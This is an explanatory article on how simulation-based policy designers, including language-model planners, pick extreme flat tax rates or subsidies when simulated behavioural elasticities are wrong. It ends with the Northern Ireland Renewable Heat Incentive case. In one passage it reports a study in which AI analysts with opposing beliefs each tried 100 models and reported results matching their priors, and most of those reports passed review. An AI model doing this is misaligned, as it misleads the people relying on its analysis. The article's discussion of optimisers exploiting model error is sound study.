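# Simple tax and subsidy rules tuned to wrong behavioural elasticities

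## What are a one-parameter rule, an elasticity and an exploited model error?

A one-parameter rule is a policy with a fixed form and one number left to choose, such as the rate of a flat income tax or the dollar amount of a per-unit subsidy. An AI system that designs economic policy can choose that number by testing candidates on a simulated population of workers or buyers. The result depends heavily on how strongly the simulated people respond to incentives. If they respond more or less strongly than real people do, the system can choose an extreme number that works well only in the simulation.

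Suppose a planning program can set only a flat tax on earnings, pays all the revenue back in equal grants, and searches for the rate that makes the grant largest. At the current rate of 30%, people earn $50,000 on average, so the grant is $15,000. The program's simulated workers hardly react to tax, so the simulated grant keeps growing until the rate reaches 91%, where the forecast is about $37,100. Real workers, in this example, react five times as strongly. At 91% their average earnings drop to about $18,000 and the grant is $16,400, compared with $23,000 at a rate of 67%.

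### Elasticity

An elasticity is the percentage change in a behaviour, such as earning or buying, when the relevant price or take-home share changes by 1%. For an income tax, the take-home share is the part of an extra dollar that people keep. Cutting a 50% tax to 45% raises it from 50 cents to 55 cents, or by 10%. If the elasticity is 0.1, as for the simulated workers above, earnings of $50,000 then rise by about 1%, to $50,500. If it is 0.5, as for the real workers in the example, they rise by about 5%, to $52,500. The elasticity of taxable income measures changes in the income people report, which can change through tax avoidance as well as through work.

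Because the definition uses the share people keep, not the tax rate, a one-point tax rise causes a larger percentage fall in that share when the rate is already high. Raising the rate from 20% to 21% lowers the share from 80 cents of each dollar to 79, a fall of 1.25%. Raising it from 90% to 91% lowers the share from 10 cents to 9, a fall of 10%.

### Flat taxes, subsidies and classes of rules

The flat tax with an equal grant is a standard model in economics. In *Optimal Labor Income Taxation*, Piketty and Saez (2012) write a person's disposable income as (1 − τ)z + R, where z is earnings, τ is the tax rate and R is the grant. They consider the model a reasonable first approximation of real tax systems because public services and transfers together are worth roughly the same to people at every income. The tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0%, or at 100%, where nobody has a reason to earn.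 Revenue is highest at a rate of 1/(1 + e) for an elasticity e, which gives 91% when e is 0.1.

Few governments want only the largest grant, and welfare weights represent their other aims. A welfare weight is the value society places on one more dollar for a given person, relative to the average person, so a dollar for someone with a weight of 2 counts double. If only people without earnings count, the best flat rate is the one that maximises revenue. If everybody's weight is 1, redistribution has no value and the best rate is zero, provided the government can fund its other spending another way. Piketty and Saez show that the best rate depends on these weights and on the elasticity of total earnings, whether people respond by changing their hours or by leaving work altogether. The rule therefore uses one number to describe how the whole population responds, and an error in that number directly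 causes an error in the rate.

Under a linear subsidy, the government pays a fixed sum for every unit people buy. Two dollars off a $20 water filter lowers the price by 10%. If the elasticity is 1.5 (omitting the minus sign economists attach to price elasticities), sales rise by about 15%. The government pays the $2 on every filter sold, including those people would have bought anyway.

The rule class is the set of policies the designer can choose from. Flat taxes form one class. Schedules with seven income brackets form a larger class, which includes flat taxes as the case where all seven rates are equal. If rates can take any value from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, there are 21 flat taxes and about 1.8 billion seven-bracket schedules. Restricting the designer to flat taxes therefore rules out nearly every schedule, but still allows flat rates as extreme as 0% and 100%.

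### The design loop

The simulated population may consist of equations, programs that learn by trial and error, or language models playing people. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) used learning programs. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models, and its system shows the loop clearly.

They drew the earning power of 100 workers from a distribution fitted to US census data and gave each worker a written persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. A planner, also a language model, proposes a tax rate for each of seven brackets. The workers then choose their weekly hours repeatedly over a simulated tax year of 128 steps, while the program shares out the revenue equally. To score the rates, the program adds up the workers' utilities (a numerical measure of how well off each one is), dividing each by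 the worker's income so that the poor count for more. The planner receives the score together with its best earlier results, changes each rate by at most 20 points, and the next tax year begins. The same loop, with one rate instead of seven, produced the 91% tax.

The loop uses census data only in its first step, and those data describe how much people earn, not how much their earnings would change under another tax, which is what an elasticity measures. The fitted distribution would match US incomes just as well if the workers ignored tax altogether. The planner reached 62% of the best attainable welfare with tax years of 8 steps, against 90% with 128 steps, because the short years ended before the workers had finished adjusting and the planner therefore measured too small a response.

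Governments have begun to consult simulated citizens on smaller matters than tax. *Before It Goes Public*, a September 2026 article by GovTech Singapore, describes how public officers in Singapore use AI personas to look for blind spots in official messages before publication.

### Noise and misspecification

Sampling noise is the chance variation in scores that comes from simulating a limited number of people for a limited time. It makes a planner too optimistic, because the best of many noisy scores is often high partly by chance. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) discusses this effect under its usual name, the optimizer's curse. More simulation reduces the noise and therefore the excess optimism.

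Misspecification is a systematic difference between the model and reality, and more samples from the model do not remove it. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate this with a test question that 40% of real students and 60% of simulated ones can answer. The confidence interval (the range of plausible values) is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, and with 18 or more it is so narrow around 60% that it excludes the true value of 40%.

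Much larger simulations have the same weakness. In *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 500 million synthetic household personas and ran 12 million of them through a decision about financing a purchase. In a separate test against 1,060 real households, another model from the same project forecast average annual consumption 19.7% below the observed figure. Adding personas would not close such a gap. In *HouseholdBench*, Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 32 tasks from US household surveys and found systematic overprediction on some tasks and underprediction on others, so there is no standard correction to apply.

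A simulator fitted to real records can still be wrong about choices that were never tried. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that always orders the same amount and always sells out. Its records show that every unit sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold as well. Tax records from a single rate have the same gap. Workers with an elasticity of 0.1 and workers with an elasticity of 0.5 can both earn $50,000 under a 30% tax, so years of data at 30% fit both elasticities equally well.

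### How a search exploits an error

A wrong model can still lead to the right choice. *SIRIS* (2026), a study of simulators in computer-systems research, restates the result that an error of the same size for every option cancels when one compares the options, while an error that differs between options can reverse their ranking. A simulator that overstated earnings by a fifth at every tax rate would predict too large a grant but still lead to the right rate. The error from a wrong elasticity does not cancel, because it grows as the rate rises above the one at which the simulator fits the data. The table gives the grants from the opening example, assuming that each elasticity is constant across rates.

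| Flat rate | Grant in the simulation (elasticity 0.1) | Grant in reality (elasticity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 67% | $31,000 | $23,000 |
| 91% | $37,100 | $16,400 |

Raising the flat rate from 67% to 91% adds about $6,100 to the simulated grant but takes about $6,600 from the real one. A policy change like this, which improves the outcome in the model but worsens the real one, exploits model error. The realised loss is the true welfare or revenue given up because the designer used the wrong model, which here is the $6,600. The real grant also falls nearly $21,000 short of the forecast $37,100, but this shortfall is not a realised loss, because no flat rate could have delivered the forecast amount.

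### Two kinds of designer

The program in the example is an optimiser that searches for a better score, and the model's error happens to make high taxes score better. Exploiting the error requires no intent or preference for high taxes.

A strategic designer starts with a preferred rule and looks for a model that supports it. This is easy for a flat tax, because the designer can determine the rate by choosing the simulated elasticity. A planner that maximises the grant will set the rate at 50% if the elasticity is 1 and at 80% if it is 0.25.

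*Cheating with (Recursive) Models* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss, 2019) shows how much an analyst can exaggerate a correlation by choosing which variables to connect. One of its motivating cases is an economist advising a politician who wants evidence that tax cuts produce growth. The analyst in the paper has unlimited data and cannot tamper with it. If the analyst links two variables through a third, the model estimates their correlation by multiplying the two correlations along the chain, and the result can reach 0.5 when the true correlation is zero. In World Health Organization data, urban population and liver cancer deaths have a correlation of 0.05, but the estimate becomes 0.43 when coal consumption is the link. The maximum rises to about 0.87 with ten variables and approaches 1 as the chain grows. The model still reproduces the mean and variance of each variable, so an audience that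 checks only those finds nothing wrong.

Simulating a population with a language model involves many such choices. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, built simulated survey respondents in 252 defensible ways, varying the model, its settings, the personal details supplied and the grouping of the questions. How closely the simulated respondents matched real ones varied substantially. When Cummins re-ran part of a published study in 66 ways, the correlation between the simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Those studies concern attitudes, not reactions to prices, so the spread for elasticities could be smaller or larger.

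In practice the optimiser and the strategic designer can be hard to tell apart. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI analysts opposing beliefs about, for instance, whether immigration erodes support for the welfare state. The researchers told every analyst to analyse the same data rigorously and did not ask for a particular answer. Each analyst tried 100 statistical models and reported one. The two groups tended to reach opposite conclusions, even after the researchers had shuffled the data so that no real link remained. Yet 86% of the reports passed an AI review for major errors, and 31 of a sample of 40 passed with a majority of human reviewers.

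### Why simple rules, and what to ask of them

The first argument for simple rules is that people can understand them. Voters can understand a flat rate, and opponents can contest it. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that their system's tax schedules put the highest rates on some middle incomes and lower ones on either side, and they conceded that no intuitive explanation was possible. Piketty and Saez also want tax policy to be easy to explain and administer, and they add that the most general optimal taxes tend to be complex and sensitive to the exact assumptions of the model. Simple rules also leave less room for fine-tuning, since a search over 21 flat taxes has far fewer chances to hit on a quirk of the simulated workers than a search over 1.8 billion schedules. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues,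 2021) suggests only that simple policies "may be more explainable or robust".

Restricting a planner to simple rules could help in two ways. It could reduce the realised loss, compared with what the same planner would have chosen from a wider class with the same faulty model, and it could make a bad choice easier to detect. It may do one without the other. A 91% flat tax would alarm anyone who read it, but would still cost $6,600 a head if a government adopted it. If the simulated workers had instead reacted too strongly, with an elasticity of 1, the planner would have chosen a 50% rate, which looks ordinary but costs about $1,900 a head.

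## How does a wrong elasticity push a flat tax to an extreme rate?

In the standard flat-tax model, a redistributive government stops short of taxing everything only because people respond to incentives, so a simulation that assumes too small an elasticity yields a tax rate close to 100%.

### Deriving the rate

Suppose a government with a 30% flat tax and average earnings of $50,000 raises the rate by one percentage point. If nobody changes their behaviour, it collects an extra $500 per person, which funds a $500 increase in everyone's grant. Economists call this extra revenue the mechanical effect.

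The $500 in extra grants comes from taxpayers, so their loss offsets part of the gain. People pay in proportion to their earnings but receive equal amounts, so the value of the transfer depends on g, the average welfare weight when each person counts in proportion to income. Suppose half the population earns nothing and has a weight of 1.5, while the other half earns $100,000 and has a weight of 0.5. All the tax comes from the second half, so g is 0.5. Society values the extra grants at $500 a head and the loss from the extra tax at $250 a head, which leaves a net gain of $250 a head.

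The behavioural loss works against this gain. The extra point lowers the take-home share from 70 cents on the dollar to 69, a fall of about 1.4%. With an elasticity of 0.5, average earnings fall by about $357, and the government loses 30% of that, or $107. The sum leaves out the workers' own loss from working less because they had already chosen their hours so that the last one was barely worth working, and giving it up leaves them almost no worse off (the envelope theorem).

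Since $250 exceeds $107, the rate should rise. As it does, each further point takes a larger percentage out of the take-home share, and the government loses a larger part of every dollar people stop earning. The best rate is the one at which gain and loss are equal. For average earnings Z and a small increase dt, the gain is (1 − g)Z dt. Earnings fall by eZ dt/(1 − t), and the treasury loses t times that amount. Setting the two equal and cancelling Z dt gives

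t/(1 − t) = (1 − g)/e, or t = (1 − g)/(1 − g + e).

Piketty and Saez derive the same formula. When g is zero, it gives the revenue-maximising rate, 1/(1 + e), which was used to calculate the 91% in the opening example.

Saez (2001), in *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates*, applied the small-change argument to a tax on high incomes only. With US data from the early 1990s and no income effects, the revenue-maximising top rate was about 1/(1 + 2e). An elasticity of 0.1 then gives 83%, compared with 91% for a flat tax. The top rate is lower than the flat rate at the same elasticity because it collects only on income above a threshold, so each extra point brings in less money for the same reduction in effort.

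### How quickly the rate approaches 100%

| Elasticity | Best flat rate, g = 0.5 | Revenue-maximising rate, g = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% |

The share of an extra dollar that people keep is e/(1 − g + e). When e is small, this is close to e/(1 − g), so halving the elasticity in a simulator nearly halves what people keep. With g at 0.5, they keep 17 cents of each extra dollar at an elasticity of 0.1 and 9 cents at 0.05. Around an elasticity of 1, the same absolute error of 0.05 moves the rate by only about one point.

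At an elasticity of zero, the best rate is 100% for every value of g below 1. When the taste for redistribution is weak (g close to 1), the elasticity must be closer to zero before the best rate nears 100%. With g at 0.9, the best rate is 17% if the elasticity is 0.5, but 91% if it is 0.01.

A planner that adds up people's utilities has some protection against extreme rates, because its g is not fixed. As taxes and grants even out incomes, moving another dollar from rich to poor does less good, and g rises. Piketty and Saez calculate that the best rate for a government that values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to a person's disposable income is 61% at an elasticity of 0.25, compared with a revenue-maximising rate of 80%. Once the rate is high, the share of earnings people keep under this rule shrinks roughly with the square root of the elasticity, so cutting the elasticity to a quarter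 roughly halves that share. The rate still reaches 100% when the elasticity reaches zero.

### What the wrong rate costs

If the elasticity e is the same at every rate, a flat tax at rate t raises t(1 − t)^e, as a fraction of what people would earn without tax. Suppose the true elasticity is 1 and the simulated one is 0.1. A planner that maximises revenue using the simulated elasticity sets the rate at 91%, expects to raise 0.715 and raises 0.083. The most it could have raised is 0.25, at a 50% rate, so it loses two thirds of the attainable revenue.

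In the reverse case, the true elasticity is 0.1 but the simulated one is 1, so the planner sets a 50% rate. It expects revenue of 0.25 and gets 0.47, almost twice as much. A 91% rate would have raised 0.715, so the planner loses about a third of the attainable revenue.

The costs differ because the two populations react differently to the same pair of rates. Raising the rate from 50% to 91% multiplies the tax on each dollar by 1.8. When the elasticity is 1, it also cuts earnings to less than a fifth, so revenue falls by two thirds. When the elasticity is 0.1, earnings fall by only 16%, so revenue grows by about half. A planner that stops at 50% misses that growth but keeps a large tax base.

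The two mistakes also differ in their effect on the existing grant. If both populations start with the 30% tax and $15,000 grant of the opening example, the planner that wrongly chooses 91% cuts the grant to about $5,900. Workers then keep 9 cents of an extra dollar instead of 70, so everyone is worse off than before the reform. The planner that wrongly chooses 50% raises the grant to about $24,200. Its realised loss is slightly larger in dollars (about $12,900 against $12,000), but that loss is a missed further improvement rather than the removal of most of an existing grant.

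Setting the simulated elasticity too low does not always lose more revenue than setting it too high. The next table varies the simulated elasticity and keeps the true one at 0.5.

| Simulated elasticity | Rate the planner sets | Attainable revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 67% | none |
| 1 | 50% | 8% |
| 2.5 | 29% | 37% |
| 5 | 17% | 60% |

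Revenue changes little near its peak, so an elasticity that is wrong by a factor of two reduces revenue by only 7% or 8%. Errors by a factor of five or ten reduce it several times as much, and at that size overestimates lose more revenue than underestimates. These losses don't include the effect on taxpayers' own incomes. Taxpayers keep only 5 cents of an extra dollar at a 95% rate, and a cut to 67% would give them both more take-home pay and a larger grant. At 17% they keep 83 cents, which partly makes up for the small grant if society gives earners any weight.

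### Beyond the range of the data

All these calculations assume that the elasticity is the same at every tax rate. Piketty and Saez point out that e and g both vary with the rate, so the formula has to be solved as an equation rather than evaluated at today's values. But if the current rate is below (1 − g)/(1 − g + e) at today's values, a small increase improves welfare, however people might behave at much higher rates.

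*A Sufficient Statistics Approach to Optimal Corporate Taxes* (Swonder and Vergara, 2025) separates the two uses in the same way. Its main US estimate comes from the 2017 cut in the federal corporate rate from 35% to 21%. Swonder and Vergara can use it to judge whether 21% is too low without knowing how firms would respond at other rates, but to calculate the best rate they have to assume that the estimate still holds there. The 2017 cut raised the share of profit that firms keep by about a fifth. By comparison, going from a 30% to a 91% income tax lowers the share of income that people keep by 87%.

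People will probably respond differently at such an extreme rate. Kopczuk (2025), in *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity*, explains that people reduce their taxable income until cutting it by another dollar would cost them as much as the tax they would save. An accounting arrangement that costs 40 cents for every dollar it hides is worth using at a 91% rate but not at 30%, so it would not appear in tax records from years when the rate was 30%.

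The elasticity may also depend on the size of the reform. Dufour, Michaud and Smart (2026), in *Salience and the Elasticity of Taxable Income*, found that people with higher incomes respond more to changes in top tax rates. They think this is because those people's average tax rate changes more, which makes the reform more noticeable, rather than because their underlying willingness to trade income for leisure is different. If they are right, an elasticity estimated from a small reform may be too low for a large one.

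The gap widens further because most corporate estimates cover short-run responses, and Swonder and Vergara expect long-run ones to be larger. Income taxes may also lead people to choose different schooling and careers, which comparisons of the years just before and after a reform cannot capture.

Even if preferences don't change, the relevant elasticity depends on the tax rate. A tax makes work pay less, but it also makes people poorer, which can lead them to work more. The compensated elasticity leaves out this second effect, which the uncompensated elasticity includes. Piketty and Saez show that the formula needs something close to the compensated elasticity when the tax is near zero and the uncompensated one at the revenue-maximising rate. *Substitution and Income Effects of Labor Income Taxation* (Graber, Håvarstein and colleagues, 2026), which draws partly on how lottery winners changed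 their earnings, estimates a compensated elasticity of 0.1 and an uncompensated one of 0.0 for people on middle incomes. If everyone behaved like this group, the revenue-maximising rate would be 91% with the first figure and 100% with the second. For high earners, the paper estimates 0.45 and 0.3, and it concludes that cutting top rates would raise revenue.

### Avoidance and enforcement

Piketty and Saez model workers who can move some income into a form taxed at a lower rate. Suppose the elasticity of taxable income is 0.5, and only 0.1 of that comes from changes in real earnings. If the sheltered income is untaxed, the revenue-maximising rate is 67%. If it is taxed at 30%, the treasury recovers part of the lost revenue and the rate rises to about 75%. If the government can close the loophole at no cost, only the real response remains and the rate is about 91%.

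Tax law creates some loopholes, such as exemptions for fringe benefits, and a legislature can repeal them. Others, such as undeclared cash sales and accounts abroad, are hard to close. The elasticity therefore depends partly on policy. Kopczuk cites evidence that enforcement changes how strongly people respond to property taxes in the Democratic Republic of Congo and to import tariffs in India.

A planner that treats the elasticity as fixed can even move the rate in the wrong direction. Kopczuk describes a case in which the best policy with the existing tax base is to make taxes less progressive, but it may be to make them more progressive once the government can broaden the base, which lowers the elasticity. A simulation that leaves out avoidance can lead to the opposite mistake. The simulated workers of Karten and colleagues choose only their weekly hours and cannot hide income, so any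 elasticity measured from them applies to a country with perfect enforcement.

Even a correctly measured elasticity can lead a planner to set an extreme tax rate. *Taxing the Unresponsive* (Bingley and Lanot, 2026) uses Danish data to estimate elasticities under six tax regimes between 1980 and 2022. Employees had an elasticity of about 0.01 throughout, while for the self-employed it ranged from 0.05 to 0.45, depending on how easily they could shift income. The elasticity for employees was low because institutions limit how they can change their reported income, not because they rarely adjust it. A planner that applied 0.01 to everyone would set a revenue-maximising rate of 99%. At that rate, many employees would have reason to become self-employed, and the estimate would no longer apply to them.

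### What published estimates imply

Economists have disagreed about the elasticity of taxable income for three decades. *Panel Estimation of Taxable Income Elasticities with Heterogeneity and Endogenous Budget Sets* (2025) cites published estimates ranging from −1.3 to 3. The highest, from Martin Feldstein in 1995, implies a revenue-maximising rate of 25%. The lowest implies that people report more income when it is taxed more heavily, so an optimiser using it would raise the rate to whatever ceiling its programmers had set. Several studies after Feldstein's put the elasticity near 0.5, and more recent ones put it between 0.6 and 1.4.

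The US tax reform of 1986, which Feldstein studied, also shows why early estimates could be too high. The reform cut personal tax rates below the corporate rate, and many businesses switched to a legal form whose profits count as the owners' personal income. Part of the rise in personal taxable income was therefore income that had previously been taxed as corporate income. Kopczuk argues that an elasticity estimated from personal returns alone cannot measure the effect on total revenue.

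*The Elasticity of Taxable Income* (Neisser 2021) collects 1,720 estimates from 61 studies. They average 0.287 for income before deductions and 0.403 for income after deductions, which imply revenue-maximising rates of 78% and 71%. The average for income after deductions ranges from 0.074 to 0.827 depending on the statistical method alone. The estimates depend heavily on how researchers separate the effect of a tax change from income growth that would have happened anyway. More detailed controls for income always lowered the estimate, but Neisser could not establish which controls are right.

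Researchers' expectations also affect which estimates get published. Neisser found signs that researchers report statistically significant results more often, and found unusually many estimates between 0 and 0.4 and just below 1. Economists generally trust values from 0 to 1, so published estimates may agree partly because of selective reporting.

The table converts several of these ranges into tax rates with the formula 1/(1 + e). The ranges concern different groups and definitions of income, so the rates are not alternatives for a single tax.

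| Estimates | Elasticity | Revenue-maximising flat rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bingley and Lanot, employees | 0.01 | 99% |
| Bingley and Lanot, self-employed | 0.05 to 0.45 | 95% to 69% |
| Neisser, before deductions, by method | 0.053 to 0.120 | 95% to 89% |
| Neisser, after deductions, by method | 0.074 to 0.827 | 93% to 55% |
| Piketty and Saez, range of most estimates | 0.1 to 0.4 | 91% to 71% |
| Recent higher estimates | 0.6 to 1.4 | 63% to 42% |

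A plausible elasticity can therefore produce an extreme rate. The 91% tax comes from an elasticity of 0.1, which is within the range that Piketty and Saez give for most estimates. By their figures, even the most heavily taxed countries collect only around half of national income.

Estimates vary more widely for corporate taxes. Swonder and Vergara found 28 estimates, in 18 papers, of how taxable profits respond to the share firms keep after tax. The estimates range from 0.08 to 4.79, with a median of 0.64. When Swonder and Vergara pooled the 19 estimates that had standard errors, nearly all the variation came from real differences between settings rather than sampling noise. An average across many countries may therefore be wrong for any one of them. In *The Elasticity of Corporate Taxable Income Across Countries*, Agostini and colleagues (2026) applied a single method to tax returns from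 sixteen countries and still obtained elasticities from 0.08 to 1.9.

Swonder and Vergara then calculated the best corporate tax rate at different points in the range of elasticities they collected, giving firm owners no welfare weight. The best rate is 42.5% at the 25th percentile (an elasticity of 0.18), 30.6% at the median, 21.2% at the 75th percentile and 8.7% at the maximum. They warn against reading much into the exact figures because the estimates come from such different settings, but the choice of study can clearly determine whether a corporate tax looks too high or too low.

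None of these rates comes near 100%, although some of the elasticities are as low as those behind a 91% income tax. In the corporate formula, a higher tax also lowers wages, which hurts workers and reduces income tax revenue. This limits the rate even when profits do not respond, so with the same inputs and a profit elasticity of zero, the best corporate rate would be about 50%. An error in the profit elasticity alone therefore cannot push this tax to the extremes that a flat income tax reaches. An error in the wage response also moves the rate; if wages did not respond at all, the best rate at the median profit elasticity would be 55.3% instead of 30.6%.

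## When does the same error make a linear subsidy too large?

Whether a wrong elasticity makes a subsidy too large depends on the government's objective. If the government has to reach a target for uptake, a simulation that understates people's response makes the subsidy far too large. Under other objectives, the same error makes no difference or makes the subsidy too small.

Suppose farmers plant 1,000 trees a year and sell them to a timber company for $10 each. Each tree also reduces flooding, which is worth $10 to people downstream. The government can add a fixed payment per tree. The number of trees planted is proportional to p^h, where p is the price farmers receive, including the subsidy, and h is the elasticity. A 50% higher price leads to 50% more trees if h is 1, but about 8% more if h is 0.2.

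### Correcting an external benefit

The government's only aim may be to make farmers take the flood benefit into account. Assume that each dollar paid to farmers costs taxpayers exactly a dollar. Farmers plant until the last tree costs them as much as they receive for it. With a $6 subsidy, the last tree costs $16 but is worth $20 to society, so another one would bring a net gain of about $4. That gain falls to zero when the subsidy reaches $10.

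The best subsidy therefore equals the external benefit b, whatever the elasticity. If Q(s) is the number of trees planted at subsidy s, a small increase in s changes welfare at the rate (b − s)Q′(s). The elasticity affects Q′, the number of extra trees, but the product is still zero at s = b. With a $10 subsidy, farmers plant about 1,150 trees if the elasticity is 0.2 and 2,000 if it is 1. A designer who uses the wrong elasticity misjudges the programme's cost but still sets the right subsidy, so there is no realised loss.

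### Meeting a target or a budget

The elasticity matters as soon as the government commits itself to a number of trees. If it wants 1,500, the price has to rise until (1 + s/p)^h = 1.5, where p is the base price of $10. The subsidy is then

s = p(1.5^(1/h) − 1).

If the simulated elasticity is 0.2, the planner multiplies the price by 1.5 to the fifth power, or 7.6, which takes a subsidy of about $66. If the true elasticity is 1, a subsidy of $5 (half the base price) would have been enough. At $66, real farmers plant 7,600 trees, 7.6 times the base level. The government spends about $501,000, five times the $99,000 it planned and 67 times the $7,500 it needed. Part of that money is extra income for farmers, not wasted resources, but the last trees cost nearly $76 each to plant and are worth only $20 to society.

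| Simulated elasticity (true value 1) | Subsidy per tree | Trees planted | Spending compared with plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $567 | 57,700 | 38 times |
| 0.2 | $66 | 7,600 | 5 times |
| 0.5 | $12.50 | 2,250 | 1.5 times |
| 1 | $5 | 1,500 | as planned |
| 2 | $2.25 | 1,225 | 0.8 times |

Halving the simulated elasticity squares the multiple by which the planner raises the price. A flat tax cannot exceed 100%, but this formula sets no upper limit on the subsidy. Overestimating the elasticity costs much less. If the simulated elasticity is 1 and the true one is 0.2, the planner sets a $5 subsidy, gets 1,084 trees, which is below its target, and spends $5,400 instead of the planned $7,500.

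The mistake is smaller when the government fixes a budget than when it fixes a target. Suppose it has $7,500 and wants to set the highest subsidy rate it can afford. A planner using a simulated elasticity of 0.2 expects to pay for few extra trees, and so sets the subsidy at $6.76 instead of $5. Real farmers plant 1,676 trees, and the bill comes to about $11,300, which is about 50% over budget.

### Paying with costly public funds

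Taxes discourage some work and investment, so raising a dollar usually costs people more than a dollar. Suppose it costs $1.30, and the government values farmers' income the same as anyone else's. The first dollar of subsidy per tree pays farmers $1,000 for the 1,000 trees they would have planted anyway, and raising that money costs taxpayers $300 more than farmers gain. The flood benefit of the additional trees has to make up for this loss. A stronger response means more additional trees, so the best subsidy rises with the elasticity.

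If λ is the extra cost of raising a dollar (0.3 here), the best subsidy is

s = (hb − λp)/(h(1 + λ) + λ),

or zero if this is negative. It is zero for an elasticity of 0.2, $4.38 for an elasticity of 1 and $6.91 for an elasticity of 5. However large the elasticity, the subsidy cannot exceed b/(1 + λ), or $7.69, so it always stays below b.

Here, overestimating the response makes the subsidy too large. If the simulated elasticity is 1 and the true one is 0.2, the planner sets a subsidy of $4.38 when the best choice is none. Farmers plant only 75 more trees, and society is about $800 a year worse off than without the programme. The reverse error leads the planner to offer no subsidy and miss a gain of about $1,500 a year. That loss is larger in this example, but it leaves people no worse off than they were.

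### Solutions at the edge of the range

An optimiser chooses a moderate subsidy only if the benefit of raising it further eventually runs out. This never happens when the objective is linear in the subsidy s, because the score is a + cs and each extra dollar changes it by c at every rate. The best subsidy is therefore the highest allowed if c is positive and the lowest allowed if c is negative. If c is zero, all rates score the same.

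When simulated farmers ignore prices, the objective is linear in the subsidy. They plant 1,000 trees at any subsidy, so each extra dollar per tree gives them $1,000 and costs taxpayers $1,300. If farmers have a welfare weight of 1.25, that $1,000 is worth $1,250, so each extra dollar per tree lowers the score by $50 and the best subsidy is zero. If their weight is 1.35, each extra dollar raises the score by $50, and the best subsidy is the largest the programmers permit, whether that is $20 or $2,000. Similarly, the flat tax reaches 100% at an elasticity of zero because revenue is then proportional to the rate.

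A designer can also produce an edge solution by fitting a straight line to real data. The line may describe uptake well over the narrow range of subsidies that people have faced. But if the designer gives every unit of uptake a fixed value and leaves out the cost, the score keeps rising with the subsidy. The optimiser then picks the largest subsidy allowed, where the data support the line least.

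### The Renewable Heat Incentive

People set the linear subsidy in Northern Ireland's Renewable Heat Incentive (RHI) badly without using an optimiser. The scheme offered businesses 20 years of payments, at a fixed sum for every kilowatt-hour (kWh) of heat they produced with wood-burning boilers and other renewable systems. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Investment launched it in November 2012 to help meet a target of 10% renewable heat by 2020. The resulting scandal contributed to the fall of Northern Ireland's government in January 2017. In *The Report of the Independent Public Inquiry into the Non-domestic Renewable Heat Incentive* (2020), Coghlin, O'Brien and MacLean reconstructed what had happened from some 1.2 million pages of evidence. Their investigation is known as the RHI Inquiry.

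The department hired a consultancy, CEPA, to calculate a tariff that would cover the extra cost of buying and running a renewable boiler instead of an oil one, plus a return of about 12% on the investment. Because the tariff was paid per unit of heat, CEPA had to assume how much heat a boiler would produce. It chose a load factor of 17%, equivalent to about 1,490 hours a year at full power. An owner who ran the boiler for longer would therefore recover the purchase price more than once. A departmental economist calculated in 2016 that a load factor of 50% would have raised the return from 12% to 73%. CEPA had not shown the department how the return would change with the load factor.

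In June 2011 CEPA first recommended a tariff of 4.5p per kWh for boilers below 100 kilowatts (kW). This was less than the price of wood pellets, so CEPA saw no need to pay a lower rate for heavy use. Respondents to a public consultation then asked for more generous tariffs. In February 2012 CEPA raised the tariff to 5.9p after basing its calculation on a larger boiler with a higher cost per kilowatt. Pellets cost 4.39p per kWh, or about 5.2p per kWh of useful heat by officials' estimate, so owners could now profit from producing heat that nobody needed.

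The department's business case nevertheless repeated the 2011 statement that the tariff was below the cost of fuel. The Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Report by the Comptroller and Auditor General for Northern Ireland* (2016) points out that the same document listed both prices. CEPA's spreadsheet had automatically flagged the problem and calculated a two-part tariff, but CEPA missed the warning and never gave the department the full model. The RHI Inquiry also found that officials had misunderstood the method. They started with the price of pellets and added the other costs, so they expected the tariff to be higher than the fuel price. The tariff should have covered only the extra cost compared with oil, and pellets were generally cheaper than oil.

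### The missing controls

Great Britain had a similar scheme, but with a tiered tariff. Owners of smaller wood-burning boilers received the full tariff for the first 1,314 hours of use each year, or 15% of the year, and a lower rate after that. British officials initially set the lower rate at 1.9p, below the cost of fuel. In March 2011 they explained that the lower rate would remove the reward for wasting heat and avoid overpaying businesses that needed a lot of heat. In July 2012 they added a power to suspend new applications if the budget was at risk, and in April 2013 they replaced that power with automatic tariff cuts for new entrants when demand grew. Northern Ireland launched its scheme with none of these controls and no limit on the heat an owner could claim for.

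Choosing a tariff was itself risky for a government with a target and a limited budget. NERA, another consultancy, had warned British officials in 2008 that a tariff was much less certain to achieve a given level of output than an obligation with a fixed quantity. CEPA found that competitive grants from a fixed fund would produce the most heat at the lowest cost. Coghlin and colleagues concluded that some officials already preferred a tariff, and that the department should have told its minister that the grants were a cost-effective alternative.

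### Uptake and cost

At first the scheme's subsidy seemed too low. By March 2015 the department had spent only £10 million of a £25 million budget, and it had been looking for ways to increase demand. But monthly spending had risen from £129,000 in March 2014 to about £1.2 million a year later. Much of the growth came from poultry farms. By April 2015, 360 of the 782 sheds supplying one large chicken producer, Moy Park, had switched to wood-burning boilers.

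On 8 September 2015 the department announced tiering for new applicants, but it needed ten weeks to change the law. Businesses rushed to join before the new rules took effect on 18 November. The table gives the Audit Office's figures.

| Period | Applications | Forecast cost over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 to March 2015 | 564 | £285 million |
| April to September 2015 | 359 | £195 million |
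| October 2015 | 429 | £250 million |
| November 2015 | 452 | £235 million |
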